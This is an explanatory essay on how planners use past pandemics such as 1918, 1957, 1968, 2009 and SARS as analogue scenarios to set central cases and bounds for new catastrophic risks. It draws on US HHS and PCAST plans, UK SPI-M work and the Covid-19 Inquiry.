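# Using past events as scenarios to bound the outcomes of new catastrophic risks

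## How planners turn past events into scenarios

A government preparing for an influenza pandemic has to decide how many deaths to plan for before the virus that will cause them exists. In its November 2005 pandemic plan, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimated that a moderate pandemic would kill 209,000 Americans and a severe one 1,903,000. It extrapolated these figures from the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

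Planners turn past events into scenarios when a risk is novel, which here means that either no event of the same kind has happened before or too few have happened to estimate how often events of each size occur. Influenza pandemics are novel because there have been too few of them. They come three or four times a century, according to the *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009) by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). A coronavirus pandemic had no agreed precedent before 2020, and a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, meaning AI systems at or beyond the present frontier, has none now.

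An analogue is a past event that planners choose because they think it resembles the event they are planning for. An analogue scenario describes a possible future event whose course and size come from an analogue. One example is the severe pandemic in the US plan, labelled "1918-like". The central case is the analogue or scenario that planners treat as the best guide to what will happen. A bound is a lower or upper limit they place on the outcome.

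### The four steps

Planners choose past events, adjust them to present conditions, name one as the central case, and set a lower and an upper bound. In practice, they often skip a step or combine two, as in the US plan.

HHS based its scenarios on a comparison of all three twentieth-century pandemics. In each, about 30% of the US population fell ill and about half of the sick sought medical care. But an estimated 500,000 Americans died in the 1918 pandemic and 34,000 in the 1968 one, a difference that HHS attributed largely to the virulence of the viruses. It therefore kept the numbers of illnesses and doctor visits the same in both scenarios, at 90 million and 45 million, and varied the outcomes from hospital admission onward. The moderate scenario has 865,000 admissions and the severe one has 9.9 million.

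The simplest adjustment is for population. *Stockpiling Supplies for the Next Influenza Pandemic*, a 2009 journal report, lists the population behind the US figures as 300 million. PCAST gives 500,000 to 750,000 US deaths for 1918, when the population was a third of its 2009 size. Tripling those figures gives 1.5 to 2.25 million, a range that includes the severe scenario. The moderate scenario is harder to reproduce. PCAST's 70,000 deaths among 170 million people in 1957–58 scale up to about 124,000. The 34,000 deaths of 1968, among a population that CDC, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts at 201 million, scale up to about 51,000. The plan labels its moderate scenario "1958/68-like", but its figure of 209,000 deaths is well above both results, so the extrapolation must have involved more than population.

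Medicine and immunity also change between pandemics. HHS left out the possible effects of interventions that did not exist during the twentieth-century pandemics and assumed that everyone would be susceptible. Both choices raise its figures. PCAST thought that some people may have had partial immunity in 1968 because the new virus resembled the one already circulating, and that this may help explain the low death toll.

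HHS reasoned that nobody could predict the virulence of the next virus, so its plan presents two scenarios and treats neither as the central case. PCAST was more specific in August 2009, after the new swine flu virus had emerged. It wrote that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 "may be" the most analogous to the new outbreak, which it placed between two extremes: the disaster of 1918 and the false alarm of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a virus that never spread beyond one army base.

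Planners commonly use the mildest and worst of their analogues as bounds, though the result depends heavily on how they adjust them. CDC's *Pandemic Influenza Plan*, the 2017 update of the US plan, combines three levels of severity with two rates of illness, 20% and 30%. Its scenarios range from 48,000 to 1.93 million deaths. Between 2005 and 2017, the top of the range hardly changed, while the bottom fell by more than three quarters. The moderate scenario now covered 48,000 to 72,000 deaths, yet CDC's *HHS Pandemic Planning Scenarios*, a chart that places past pandemics by severity and transmissibility, still lists both 1957 and 1968 as "moderate". Scaled to the population of 320 million used for the 2017 figures, the 1968 pandemic would cause about 54,000 deaths and the 1957 pandemic about 132,000. The moderate figure based on these two pandemics was therefore too high for both in 2005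 and too low for 1957 in 2017, at least when deaths are adjusted only for population.

The lower bound of the 2017 range is also higher than the death toll of the most recent pandemic planners could have used. The CDC estimates that the 2009 pandemic killed about 12,500 Americans, and that year falls within the chart's "seasonal range", below all the pandemic scenarios. A lower bound like this is the mildest outcome that planners think worth preparing for, though milder ones are possible. Planners also choose the upper bound. British planners use the reasonable worst case, a challenging but plausible version of the risk.

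### Scenarios, predictions and planning assumptions

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, which events can prove wrong, while a scenario describes something that could happen. People easily confuse the two once a scenario has numbers in it. PCAST described an autumn wave that would kill between 30,000 and 90,000 Americans and stressed that this was "a planning scenario, not a prediction". The trade magazine EHS Today headlined its story *President’s Advisors Predict as many as 90,000 H1N1 Flu Deaths*. *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009), published two days after the report by CIDRAP's infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, noted that the projections of illness and death seemed to be drawing most of the public's attention, ahead of the report's many recommendations.

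A planning assumption is a figure that a government tells organisations to prepare for, whether or not it expects that figure to occur. It can differ from the scenario it is based on. *Pandemic Influenza*, a UK government risk assessment written some time after April 2012, has a national scenario in which half the population falls ill and 2.5% of the sick die, causing up to 750,000 deaths. At those rates, an area of 700,000 people would have 8,750 deaths. The assessment advises planners for such an area to prepare for around 3,000, partly because very widespread illness and very severe illness are unlikely to occur together, and partly because there are practical limits to what a local service can do.

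The national figure came from SPI-M, the Scientific Pandemic Infections Group on Modelling (formerly the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling). Under its terms of reference, SPI-M gives the Department of Health and Social Care and wider government expert advice based on infectious disease analysis, modelling and epidemiology (SPI-M, 2026). SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, gives UK ministers a consensus view of the science during a national emergency but does not make decisions.

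### From illness to deaths

Two rates turn a population into a number of deaths. The clinical attack rate is the share of the population that falls ill during the epidemic. The case fatality ratio is the share of people with the disease who die of it. Multiplied together, they give

deaths = population × clinical attack rate × case fatality ratio.

CDC puts the attack rate of the 1957 pandemic at 28% and its case fatality ratio at 0.1%. At those rates, 28,000 people in a town of 100,000 would fall ill and 28 would die. In the severe scenario of the 2005 US plan, 30% of people fall ill, and dividing deaths by cases gives a case fatality ratio of 2.1%. In the same town, 30,000 people would fall ill and about 634 would die, which is more than twenty times as many deaths from nearly the same number of cases.

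Rounding a small case fatality ratio can change the estimated death rate considerably. PCAST's figure of 70,000 deaths among 170 million Americans in 1957–58 equals 41 per 100,000, but the multiplication above gave 28. A case fatality ratio of 0.15% would account for the difference, and most tables would round that to 0.1% or 0.2%.

The two rates also have to be based on the same definition of a case. In SPI-M's modelling summary (2013, last updated 2018), the case fatality ratio is deaths divided by the number "clinically attacked". The British statisticians' group Radical Statistics explains that this means people with symptoms. Other documents, including the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Reference Table of Previous Pandemics and Major Epidemics* (2023), use "attack rate" for the share infected, with or without symptoms. The table gives a rate of more than 90% for 1957, because the virus kept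 circulating until nearly everyone had been exposed to it. Multiplying that rate by CDC's 0.1% would give at least 90 deaths in the town, more than three times too many.

Planners can use past events to set the timing of a scenario as well as its size. According to Radical Statistics, the SPI-M summary puts 10% of all deaths in the peak week of the 1919 pandemic wave, 17% in that of 1958 and 10% in that of 2009. If 634 people in a town die, about 63 would die in the worst week under the 1919 profile and about 108 under the 1958 profile, a difference that affects how much space a mortuary needs.

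### The past pandemics

Nearly all planning of this kind uses the same few pandemics. The figures below come from the *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19.

| Pandemic | Deaths worldwide | UK deaths | Case fatality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–94, "Russian flu" | 1 million | 132,000 | 0.1–0.28% |
| 1918–20, "Spanish flu" | 50 million | 228,000 | 2.5–10% |
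| 1957–59, "Asian flu" | 1.1 million | 5,000 | 0.017–0.1% |
| 1968–70, "Hong Kong flu" | 2 million | 37,500 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 2009–10, "swine flu" | 284,000 | 457 (official count) | 0.01–0.02% |
| 2019 onwards, Covid-19 | 22 million | 225,668 (official count) | 0.67–1.18% of all infections |

The last entry, for Covid-19, is an infection fatality ratio. Its denominator includes people who never had symptoms, so Covid-19 looks less deadly than it would if measured like the other rows. The other ratios are from the beginning of each outbreak, and these almost always fall later as immunity spreads and treatment improves.

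All the death tolls are rough. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's fuller table gives ranges of 17.4 million to 100 million deaths for 1918 and 17.7 million to 30.6 million for Covid-19. The Inquiry treats the 1 million for 1889 as probably a significant underestimate, since Britain and Ireland alone account for 132,000. The cause of the 1889 pandemic is also uncertain, and the candidates are an influenza virus and a coronavirus that now causes common colds.

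Even the order of the pandemics by severity can change with the country and the method of counting. PCAST calls the 1968 pandemic the mildest of the twentieth century, and in the United States it killed about half as many people as the 1957 pandemic. In the British column, 1968 is more than seven times as deadly as 1957. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the 1957 figure covers only excess respiratory deaths in England and Wales, while the 1968 figure adds cardiovascular deaths. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also cites a narrower 1968 count of 24,600 excess deaths from pneumonia and influenza, which is still above the 1957 figure. Planners using good national data to find a mild analogue would therefore pick 1968 in the United States and 1957 in Britain.

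### Other ways to estimate a new risk

A reference class is a set of past events that planners treat as one kind and use to estimate the frequency and size of future ones. When the class is large, planners don't have to choose one event as the best guide. Seasonal influenza, for example, returns every winter and kills 30,000 to 40,000 Americans, PCAST estimates, and planners can use decades of records to calculate how often a season exceeds a given death toll. The UK risk assessment *Pandemic Influenza* applies the same reasoning to pandemics, with far fewer events. It counts four in a hundred years, one of them about as lethal as its own scenario, and concludes that the chance of a pandemic that lethal is roughly 1 in 20 over five years. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a single event, the 1918 pandemic. A second pandemic like it in the same century would have doubled the estimate,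 and without 1918 this method would have produced no estimate.

A causal model calculates outcomes from the process that produces the harm. According to SPI-M's *Minutes 18 September 2023*, the UK Health Security Agency presented one to the group to judge the benefit of stockpiling a vaccine against H5 bird flu. It was a compartmental model that ran for six months. Compartmental models divide a population into groups, such as the susceptible, the infected and the recovered, and calculate how people move between them over time. Planners can use such a model to estimate what would happen if a vaccine arrived in week ten, which no analogue can show. But the model still needs values for a virus that nobody has seen. The agency took its core assumptions from expert advice. Planners often take theirs from past pandemics, so a causal model can still depend on analogues. The 2005 US plan, for example,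 assumes that each sick person infects about two others, which is the type of assumption these models use.

Planners can also ask experts directly how likely an event is. Formal elicitation asks for numerical probabilities, but the Covid-19 Inquiry heard looser, verbal judgements. ITV News' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023) reported that Professor David Alexander told the Inquiry another pandemic was "an inevitability" and that he was "slightly surprised" to find a 2021 government review calling it a "realistic probability". Hallett gives the review's wording as the weaker "realistic possibility". She also cites Professor Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on disease surveillance, for whom a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. None of these phrases gives a number of deaths, so a hospital could not use them to work out how many beds it needs. An expert may also reach such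 a judgement by thinking of 1918 or SARS. The past event then still shapes the answer, and the estimate may stay too close to the first case considered, a tendency called anchoring, but nobody else can inspect the expert's choice of event.

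## Choosing the past cases

A past event is a good analogue when it resembles the new risk in the features that drive the outcome. Finding some resemblance is not enough, because any two epidemics are alike in some ways. For a pathogen, Hallett names high adaptability, high transmissibility and the ability to spread before or without symptoms, and adds the case fatality ratio as "critically important". A past epidemic that is a good guide to how a new pathogen will spread can still be a poor guide to how many of the sick it will kill.

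### Which likenesses matter

The most obvious similarity between two diseases, that related viruses cause them, is a poor guide to severity. Influenza viruses with the same two types of surface protein, called H1N1, caused the pandemics of 1918, 1977 and 2009. Yet the case fatality ratio was below 0.1% in 1977–78, and even Hallett's lowest figure for 1918 is 125 times her highest for 2009. Better medicine explains some of the difference, and many adults in 2009 already had some immunity, according to the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling's *SPI-M Modelling Summary* (2018). Coronaviruses vary at least as much. Several cause common colds, but severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed 9.6% of its known cases in 2002–03, and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), first identified in 2012, has killed about a third.

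Severity also depends on the society a virus reaches. In *Where Will the Swine Flu Go Next?*, the historian John M. Barry thought that a virus like the 1968 one would probably kill more Americans if it returned, because more of them are now elderly or have weak immune systems. CIDRAP's *Predicting disease severity based on history is pure puffery*, written during the 2009 pandemic, argues that nobody knew how much difference the just-in-time economy would make, in which firms hold little stock, because no earlier pandemic had struck one.

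Whether an analogue is good also depends on the question. In 2020 many experts took 1918 as the precedent for Covid-19, although, as History Workshop's *Covid-19 when history has no lessons* points out, medicine and global travel had changed over the intervening century. They used it partly to learn whether social distancing works, by comparing American cities such as St Louis and Philadelphia that had responded differently in 1918. If the two viruses differ greatly in lethality, a forecast of deaths copied from 1918 is uninformative, but the comparison between cities can still be useful. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, favour using history in this way, to help planners analyse causes, and warn against relying so heavily on the past that planners neglect how the future may differ.

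### Neustadt and May's lists

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a way to check an analogue before acting on it. They thought officials facing a new situation decided too quickly what to do about it. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the procedure. Decision-makers first write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers an analogy, they list the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one. May's rule of thumb was that a list with fewer than three of each called for more discussion.

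Participants can also test their presumptions by putting odds on the outcome they expect, which reveals disagreements they could miss if they all used a word like "possible". They can then ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after a doctor who asked it in March 1976 and got no answer.

### Fort Dix and the virus of 1918

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza at the base was that winter's ordinary strain, Victoria, but on 12 February CDC's laboratory reported swine influenza in four men, including the one who had died.

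*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the US health secretary commissioned in 1977, explains why the finding caused concern. Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic. It had circulated in people for about a decade afterwards and then apparently only in pigs, so nobody under 50 was likely to have specific antibodies against it. By 10 March 1976, when CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices met to discuss a vaccine, its members had enough information to fill in both of Neustadt and May's lists.

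| Likenesses to 1918 | Differences from 1918 |
|---|---|
| Surface proteins related to those of the supposed 1918 virus | No human spread found outside the base, in the US or abroad |
| Few people under 50 with specific antibodies | Antibiotics available for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many in 1918 |
| Spread from person to person, to as many as 500 recruits | Victoria strain dominant at the base itself |
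| Young adults among the sick | Time to make a vaccine before the next season |

The likenesses are weaker than they look, even though the lists pass May's test with four entries on each side. The missing antibodies follow from the surface proteins, so the first two entries are really one. Young adults would have been the victims of almost any infection in a training camp. All four entries concern who could catch the virus, and none shows how many of the sick would die, though the high death rate is what made 1918 a catastrophe. The Fort Dix virus also resembled the swine-type virus of the 1920s, which had been mild.

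No laboratory test could measure the virus's virulence, and the cases at the base, with only one death among them, were too few to settle it. By March the army had confirmed 13 sick men and the one death, a ratio of nearly 8%, which is above most estimates for the 1918 pandemic. If 500 recruits had caught the virus, the death rate among them was 0.2%. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number of infections at more than 200, which would make the rate less than 0.5%.

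The experts had little more evidence for their presumptions about timing. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's leading influenza specialists, had just written in the *New York Times* that worldwide epidemics came every eleven years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968, which give only two intervals. Another theory was that influenza viruses recur once enough people have been born who have never been exposed to them, and that a swine-type virus was due back. This theory was based partly on a supposed match between the 1957 virus and that of 1889.

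Neustadt and Fineberg reconstruct the meeting of 10 March in their chapter *Sencer Decides*. Nobody there thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Most members seem to have privately put it at between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare figures. Few expected the virus to be as severe as that of 1918, but none would argue that it was sure to be mild. Reuel Stallones, a dean of public health from Texas, summed up the consensus: a new strain was passing between people, a pandemic had followed every new strain found before, and this time there was the knowledge and time to vaccinate everyone.

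"Every new strain found before" meant only three reasonably documented pandemics, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. The pattern was also almost inevitable, because scientists knew mainly of the strains that had spread. Before laboratories could identify strains, one that infected a few hundred people and died out would have gone unnoticed. Neustadt and Fineberg mention that swine influenza might have passed between people on other occasions since the 1920s without anyone reporting it. If it had, the Fort Dix outbreak was an ordinary event that nobody had been able to detect before.

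Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, wanted to separate making the vaccine from using it. He asked at what point, as the disease or the preparations progressed, they would stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. CDC's director, David Sencer, did not pursue the question. His staff had considered stockpiling the day before and rejected it, for reasons that had some merit. A vaccine takes two weeks to protect, influenza develops within days, and air travel could spread it across the country before the injections took effect. They also had to decide quickly, because the manufacturers needed to order eggs to grow the virus in.

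A low probability of a pandemic can justify making a vaccine without justifying giving it to everyone before the pandemic appears. Alexander's question would have made the committee say which evidence could change the plan. Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. In his memorandum to the administration, he called for immunising 213 million people in three months for $134 million, and listed among the "facts" that the new virus was related to the one that had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918.

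The advice that reached the White House did not include the private odds. In the next chapter, *Cooper Endorses*, Neustadt and Fineberg quote a note from David Mathews, then the health secretary, to the budget director on 15 March. Mathews wrote that the 1918 virus would return and that projections were that it "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Doubling the half a million deaths of 1918, because the population had doubled, gives about the same figure. His figure makes no allowance for antibiotics, which the committee five days earlier had expected to hold down the death rate.

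More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The government withheld the remaining stocks after investigators linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome. Joseph Califano, Mathews's successor, described the syndrome in his introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair* as "often paralyzing and sometimes killing".

### SARS as the only model for a new disease

British planners later made the opposite error. Before Covid-19, the UK's national risk assessments contained two scenarios for human infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza. Hallett sets out the figures from three editions, in which "casualties" are people who are harmed but survive.

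| Edition | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | New non-influenza disease: deaths | New non-influenza disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, the planners' figure for influenza was 4,100 times their figure for everything else. Covid-19, which is not influenza, later killed 225,668 people in the UK by the official count. That is over 1,100 times the number in the scenario for its category and just over a quarter of the number for influenza.

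The 2014 and 2016 scenarios originated in advice given in February 2013 by the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the Department of Health. The committee called a new infectious disease "likely" and "probable" but said that, beyond this, "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". Because a risk assessment needs a number, the department based one on SARS alone. The 2019 edition kept similar figures. Hallett calls the choice of SARS a significant error because it suggested to everyone who used the assessments that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

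Planners drew on SARS for the scenario. Its 200 deaths and 2,000 survivors mean that 9% of cases are fatal, which is close to the actual ratio for SARS. The UK had four cases of SARS and no deaths, so the scenario had more than 500 times as many cases, and planners may well have thought it cautious. But it still described an outbreak that stopped, as SARS did after 8,096 known cases worldwide, and did not allow for a virus that kept spreading.

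SARS stopped partly because infection without symptoms was not widespread. Health workers who find a patient can trace the patient's contacts and isolate them before they become infectious. When people spread a virus before they feel ill, or without ever feeling ill, many contacts have already passed it on by the time health workers reach them, and many cases are never found. Hallett's table lists asymptomatic infection as widespread for Covid-19 and for every influenza pandemic from 1918 onwards. In this respect, Covid-19 was more like influenza than like SARS, even though it is biologically closer to SARS.

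The 2019 planners assumed that basic contact tracing would control the new disease, while their influenza figures left out the effect of any countermeasures, which they considered too hard to predict. The two death tolls are therefore not directly comparable. Applying the SARS fatality ratio to the influenza scenario's 32.8 million cases gives about 3 million deaths, which shows roughly how much the toll depends on spread. This is not a forecast, since a virus that spreads so widely may well be less lethal, and counts of known cases miss mild ones. But the same analogue can give 200 deaths or 3 million depending on how far the disease is assumed to spread, and planners had little evidence for that assumption because the disease was, by definition, new.

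SARS in 2002–03, MERS in Saudi Arabia from 2012 and MERS in South Korea in 2015 all stopped short of a pandemic. Anyone reasoning as Stallones did in 1976 would have concluded that severe coronavirus outbreaks always do. This set of cases was also tiny, with only two viruses, and their failure to spread widely depended on those particular viruses and the response to them. British scientists had nonetheless recognised coronaviruses as a "clear and present danger".

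The government also did not prepare thoroughly for SARS, the past case it had chosen. Between 2008 and 2019 the national assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Covid-19 Inquiry asked for this plan and received only interim plans from individual health agencies, one for SARS dated 2003 and one for MERS dated 2014. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

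### How filtering shapes the set

Planners also influence the answer when they choose which cases to compare. SPI-M concentrated on "significant" pandemics, which it defined as those where relatively large numbers of people fall ill, go to hospital and die. It counted three in the twentieth century, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. SPI-M set aside the 2009 pandemic because its impact had been much lower, but kept it as an example of an outbreak that is hard to distinguish early on from a far worse one.

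By SPI-M's estimates, leaving out the 2009 pandemic raises the mildest outcome in the set at least thirtyfold. For 1918, SPI-M gives a clinical attack rate of about 25% and a case fatality ratio of about 2%, which together mean 500 deaths per 100,000 people. The 1957 figures, 30% and 0.1–0.2%, give 30 to 60 deaths per 100,000, and the 1968 figures give 70 to 140. For 2009, SPI-M suggests an attack rate of 5–10% and a case fatality ratio of around 0.01%, or at most one death per 100,000.

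Leaving out mild pandemics does no harm for some purposes. A planner working out how many hospital beds a bad pandemic would need learns little from a mild one, and SPI-M had good reason to warn against using 2009 to predict the severity of the next pandemic. But the remaining cases are a poor guide to how likely a severe pandemic is, because they were selected by severity. One of SPI-M's three significant pandemics had a case fatality ratio of 2% or more. Restoring 2009 makes that one in four, and adding 1977 and 1889 from Hallett's table makes it one in six. SPI-M wanted plans to cover the whole range of possible diseases, including outbreaks with little effect on hospitals or deaths, but its three main cases do not show that range.

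The 1889 pandemic fell outside the set for a different reason. It was significant enough to include, since its 132,000 deaths are about three times the British deaths of 1957 and 1968 combined. But SPI-M looked at the twentieth century, and its remit was influenza, while the 1889 disease may have been caused by a coronavirus. If it was, a coronavirus had already infected most of the world and killed on a pandemic scale, a possibility the 2019 scenario left out. Planners who took that seriously would have had a reason to doubt that SARS and MERS were typical.

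SPI-M could still defend starting in 1918, because planners need attack rates, age patterns and weekly death counts, and older pandemics are badly recorded. Going further back would add many cases and more variety, but with less information about each case. The historian Barry, however, counts four influenza pandemics known in detail, SPI-M's three and the one in 1889.

Even the included cases are less certain than they look in a table. SPI-M suspects that the final wave of 1919 may have been a separate pandemic caused by a different virus. Its British attack rate for 1968, around 35%, comes from a comparison with the United States. The pathogen of 1889 is uncertain, so people can interpret that case to fit current theories. In 1976, experts took it to be an earlier appearance of the 1957 influenza virus, which helped persuade them that swine influenza was due. In 2023, it appeared in the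 Inquiry's evidence as a possible coronavirus.

Including a case also does not guarantee that people will learn the right thing from it. In 1918, the obvious precedent was the 1889 pandemic, which was still within living memory. NEH's *Last Pandemic* (2020), an essay from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, describes how scientists and officials looked back to that pandemic and drew the wrong lessons, although they could have learned from it to expect a severe outbreak.

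Planners can ease the trade-off by using poorly recorded cases to show that an outcome is possible, even where the records are useless for estimating its size. The records from 1889 can't provide a reliable weekly death curve, but a planner can still add a line to the assessment stating that a coronavirus may have caused a pandemic before, and that the figure of 200 deaths assumes this will not happen again.

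### The defence of the planners

Experts throughout the Western world had advised that pandemic influenza was the greatest large-scale health emergency, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is the greatest pandemic risk. She also agrees with the expert witnesses Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer that it would be unreasonable to expect the UK to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy from 2010 to 2016, said that foreknowledge is never complete and that "surprises occur".

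Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments. She gave a more practical defence, arguing that no register can list everything. Her unit used scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting those capabilities quickly when something else happened. It did not have enough staff to write several pandemic scenarios.

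I think this is a fair argument against a long list, but that is not what was missing.

One more scenario, for a new respiratory disease that spread as widely as influenza, would have covered the gap. Hallett concluded that the recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS had made such a disease foreseeable. Influenza ranked highest, but that did not make it representative of the other pandemics that might occur.

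Adapting quickly also depends on having a system to adapt. The influenza planners treated widespread illness as unavoidable, so they saw no use for contact tracing on a national scale. Those who planned for a new disease expected a few thousand cases, which a small tracing operation could handle. Neither group had a reason to build a system that could test, trace and isolate hundreds of thousands of people, and the UK did not have one in early 2020.

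## Treating one past case as central

Planners often treat one of their chosen past events as the central case, or best guide. "Best guide" can mean the most likely outcome, the median (which the next event is as likely to exceed as to fall short of), the past event that most resembles the new one, or the event that is most useful to plan for. The most likely outcome and the median are the same when outcomes cluster evenly around a middle value. Pandemic death tolls do not cluster like that, so the four meanings can lead to very different numbers.

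### Four answers from eight pandemics

The Strategic National Risk Assessment is a US government comparison of national hazards. Its influenza chapter, *Human Pandemic Outbreak* (2015), applies the death rates of eight influenza pandemics to the 2009 US population of 307 million.

| Pandemic | Deaths in a population of 307 million |
|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 12,470 |
| 1781–82 | 46,050 |
| 1968–69 | 52,200 |
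| 1957–58 | 125,900 |
| 1832–33 | 161,200 |
| 1729–33 | 276,300 |
| 1889–90 | 522,000 |
| 1918–20 | 2,000,000 |

The figures adjust only for population, and the three oldest use death rates from England and Wales, but they are good enough to show the problem. Suppose the next pandemic is equally likely to resemble any of the eight. If planners sort the outcomes into bands of 100,000 deaths, the most likely band is the lowest, which contains three pandemics. The median is about 144,000 deaths, between the figures for 1957 and 1832. The average is about 400,000, because the 1918 pandemic accounts for more deaths than the other seven together. Only two of the eight pandemics exceed that average.

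The best planning figure depends on how bad it is to plan for too few deaths compared with too many. Suppose underestimating by one death is four times as bad as overestimating by one. The figure should then be raised as long as the chance of exceeding it is above one in five. Two of the eight pandemics exceed 276,300 deaths, a chance of one in four, so the figure should be higher than that. Only one exceeds 522,000, a chance of one in eight, so the best figure is 522,000, more than three times the median. If both errors are equally bad, the best figure is the median.

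The median is also more robust than the planning figure. The SNRA notes contain two death rates for 1889–90: 74 per 100,000 in England and Wales, and 170 per 100,000 in a group of mostly European cities. The 522,000 deaths in the table match the higher rate. The lower rate would give about 227,000, which would leave the median unchanged but reduce the planning figure to 276,300.

The table cannot show which pandemic is most similar to the next one, because that depends on the new virus.

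### What PCAST took from the past

In August 2009, PCAST wrote that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when death rates were two to four times the normal level, might be the most analogous to the new flu outbreak. But the new virus's surface protein that matters most for immunity was closest to those of the 1918 virus and the Fort Dix virus of 1976. The ages of the dead were also closer to those in 1918, when the pandemic killed unusually many healthy young adults. In the United States, 83% of those who had died of the new virus were between 5 and 64, whereas people under 65 accounted for only about 30% of deaths in 1957 and about half in 1968.

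PCAST used different pandemics for different purposes. It found 1918 most informative for its pattern of spread, in which a mild spring wave came before an autumn wave with death rates about ten times as high. The 1957 virus reached the United States in late spring and peaked in October, before a vaccine was widely available, and PCAST feared the same timing in 2009.

Scaled to the 2009 population, the death tolls PCAST gives come to about 126,000 for 1957, 51,000 for 1968 and 1.5 to 2.25 million for 1918. PCAST's "plausible scenario" of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths includes the scaled figure for 1968 but not the one for 1957, although PCAST had named both as the closest analogues.

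The mismatch arises because PCAST based the severity of its scenario on the spring outbreak rather than on either pandemic. In chapter 3 of its report, it estimated from that outbreak that 0.05% to 0.2% of people with symptoms died, and assumed that the virus would be no deadlier in the autumn. It also used the spring cases to identify the groups at high risk, such as pregnant women and people with neurological disorders. It relied more on past pandemics for the spread of the virus. New strains usually infect more people than seasonal ones because few people are immune. PCAST put the share of people they usually infect at 50–70% in one passage and 40–60% in another, then used 30–50% in the scenario itself, with 20–40% of the population falling ill. It expected the wave to start in September and peak in October, partly because earlier pandemics had come before the normal influenza season and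 partly because of the return to school and cooler weather.

These inputs give a wider range of deaths than PCAST published. If 60 to 120 million people fall ill and 0.05% to 0.2% of them die, the result is 30,000 to 240,000 deaths. The low end matches PCAST's scenario, but the high end is more than twice its published maximum of 90,000. One death per 1,000 patients, a ratio PCAST mentions in its chapter summary, would produce that maximum if 90 million people needed medical attention. PCAST did warn that its estimates of serious disease and death could be wrong by several-fold.

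### What happened

Shrestha and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)*, later estimated the pandemic's toll in the United States from April 2009 to April 2010. They extrapolated laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions from a CDC surveillance programme to the whole country and corrected for underreporting.

| | PCAST's scenario | Later estimate (range) |
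|---|---|---|
| People ill | 60–120 million | 60.8 million (43.3–89.3 million) |
| Hospital admissions | 0.9–1.8 million | 274,304 (195,086–402,719) |
| Deaths | 30,000–90,000 | 12,469 (8,868–18,306) |

The pandemic's death toll was about a tenth of the scaled figure for 1957, a quarter of the figure for 1968 and less than 1% of the figure for 1918. PCAST's scenario was closer than the 1957 or 1918 figures, but even its minimum was 2.4 times the actual toll.

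The number of people who fell ill was just inside PCAST's range, so most of the error came from severity. About 0.02% of the sick died, less than half of PCAST's lowest estimate. Vaccination may have prevented some deaths, but it works mainly by preventing illness, so it can hardly explain why so few of the sick died. A more likely reason is that many mild cases went uncounted in the spring. Laboratories had confirmed 43,677 cases by the end of July, but *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2009) estimates that the true number was between 1.8 million and 5.7 million.

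PCAST would not necessarily have done better by trusting the past pandemics. In June, CDC had based a projection on the 1957 pandemic, and it was a worse guide to what would happen than PCAST's scenario. According to the Associated Press' *Swine flu could hit up to 40 percent in US* (2009), CDC calculated that between 90,000 and several hundred thousand Americans could die over two years if a vaccine and other measures failed. The bottom of that range was the top of PCAST's and about seven times the eventual toll. CDC's projection was conditional on those measures failing, so the outcome does not refute it.

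Early data could also give a good estimate of spread. In the Los Angeles Times' *Swine flu could kill hundreds of thousands in U.S. if vaccine fails* (2009), Anne Schuchat, who ran CDC's work on immunisation and respiratory diseases, said that the virus had infected 6–8% of people in many communities that spring and would probably infect two to three times as many in winter. The later estimate of 60.8 million cases, about 20% of the population, is near the middle of the resulting 12–24% range and at the bottom of PCAST's.

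### How people read the scenario

PCAST repeated its disclaimer in the text, in the title of the scenario box and in the heading of the table of numbers. In the same chapter, it also predicted that deaths would be "at least as high, if not substantially higher" than in a seasonal epidemic, because more people would catch the virus. With seasonal influenza at 30,000 to 40,000 deaths a year, the prediction looks wrong by a factor of two or more.

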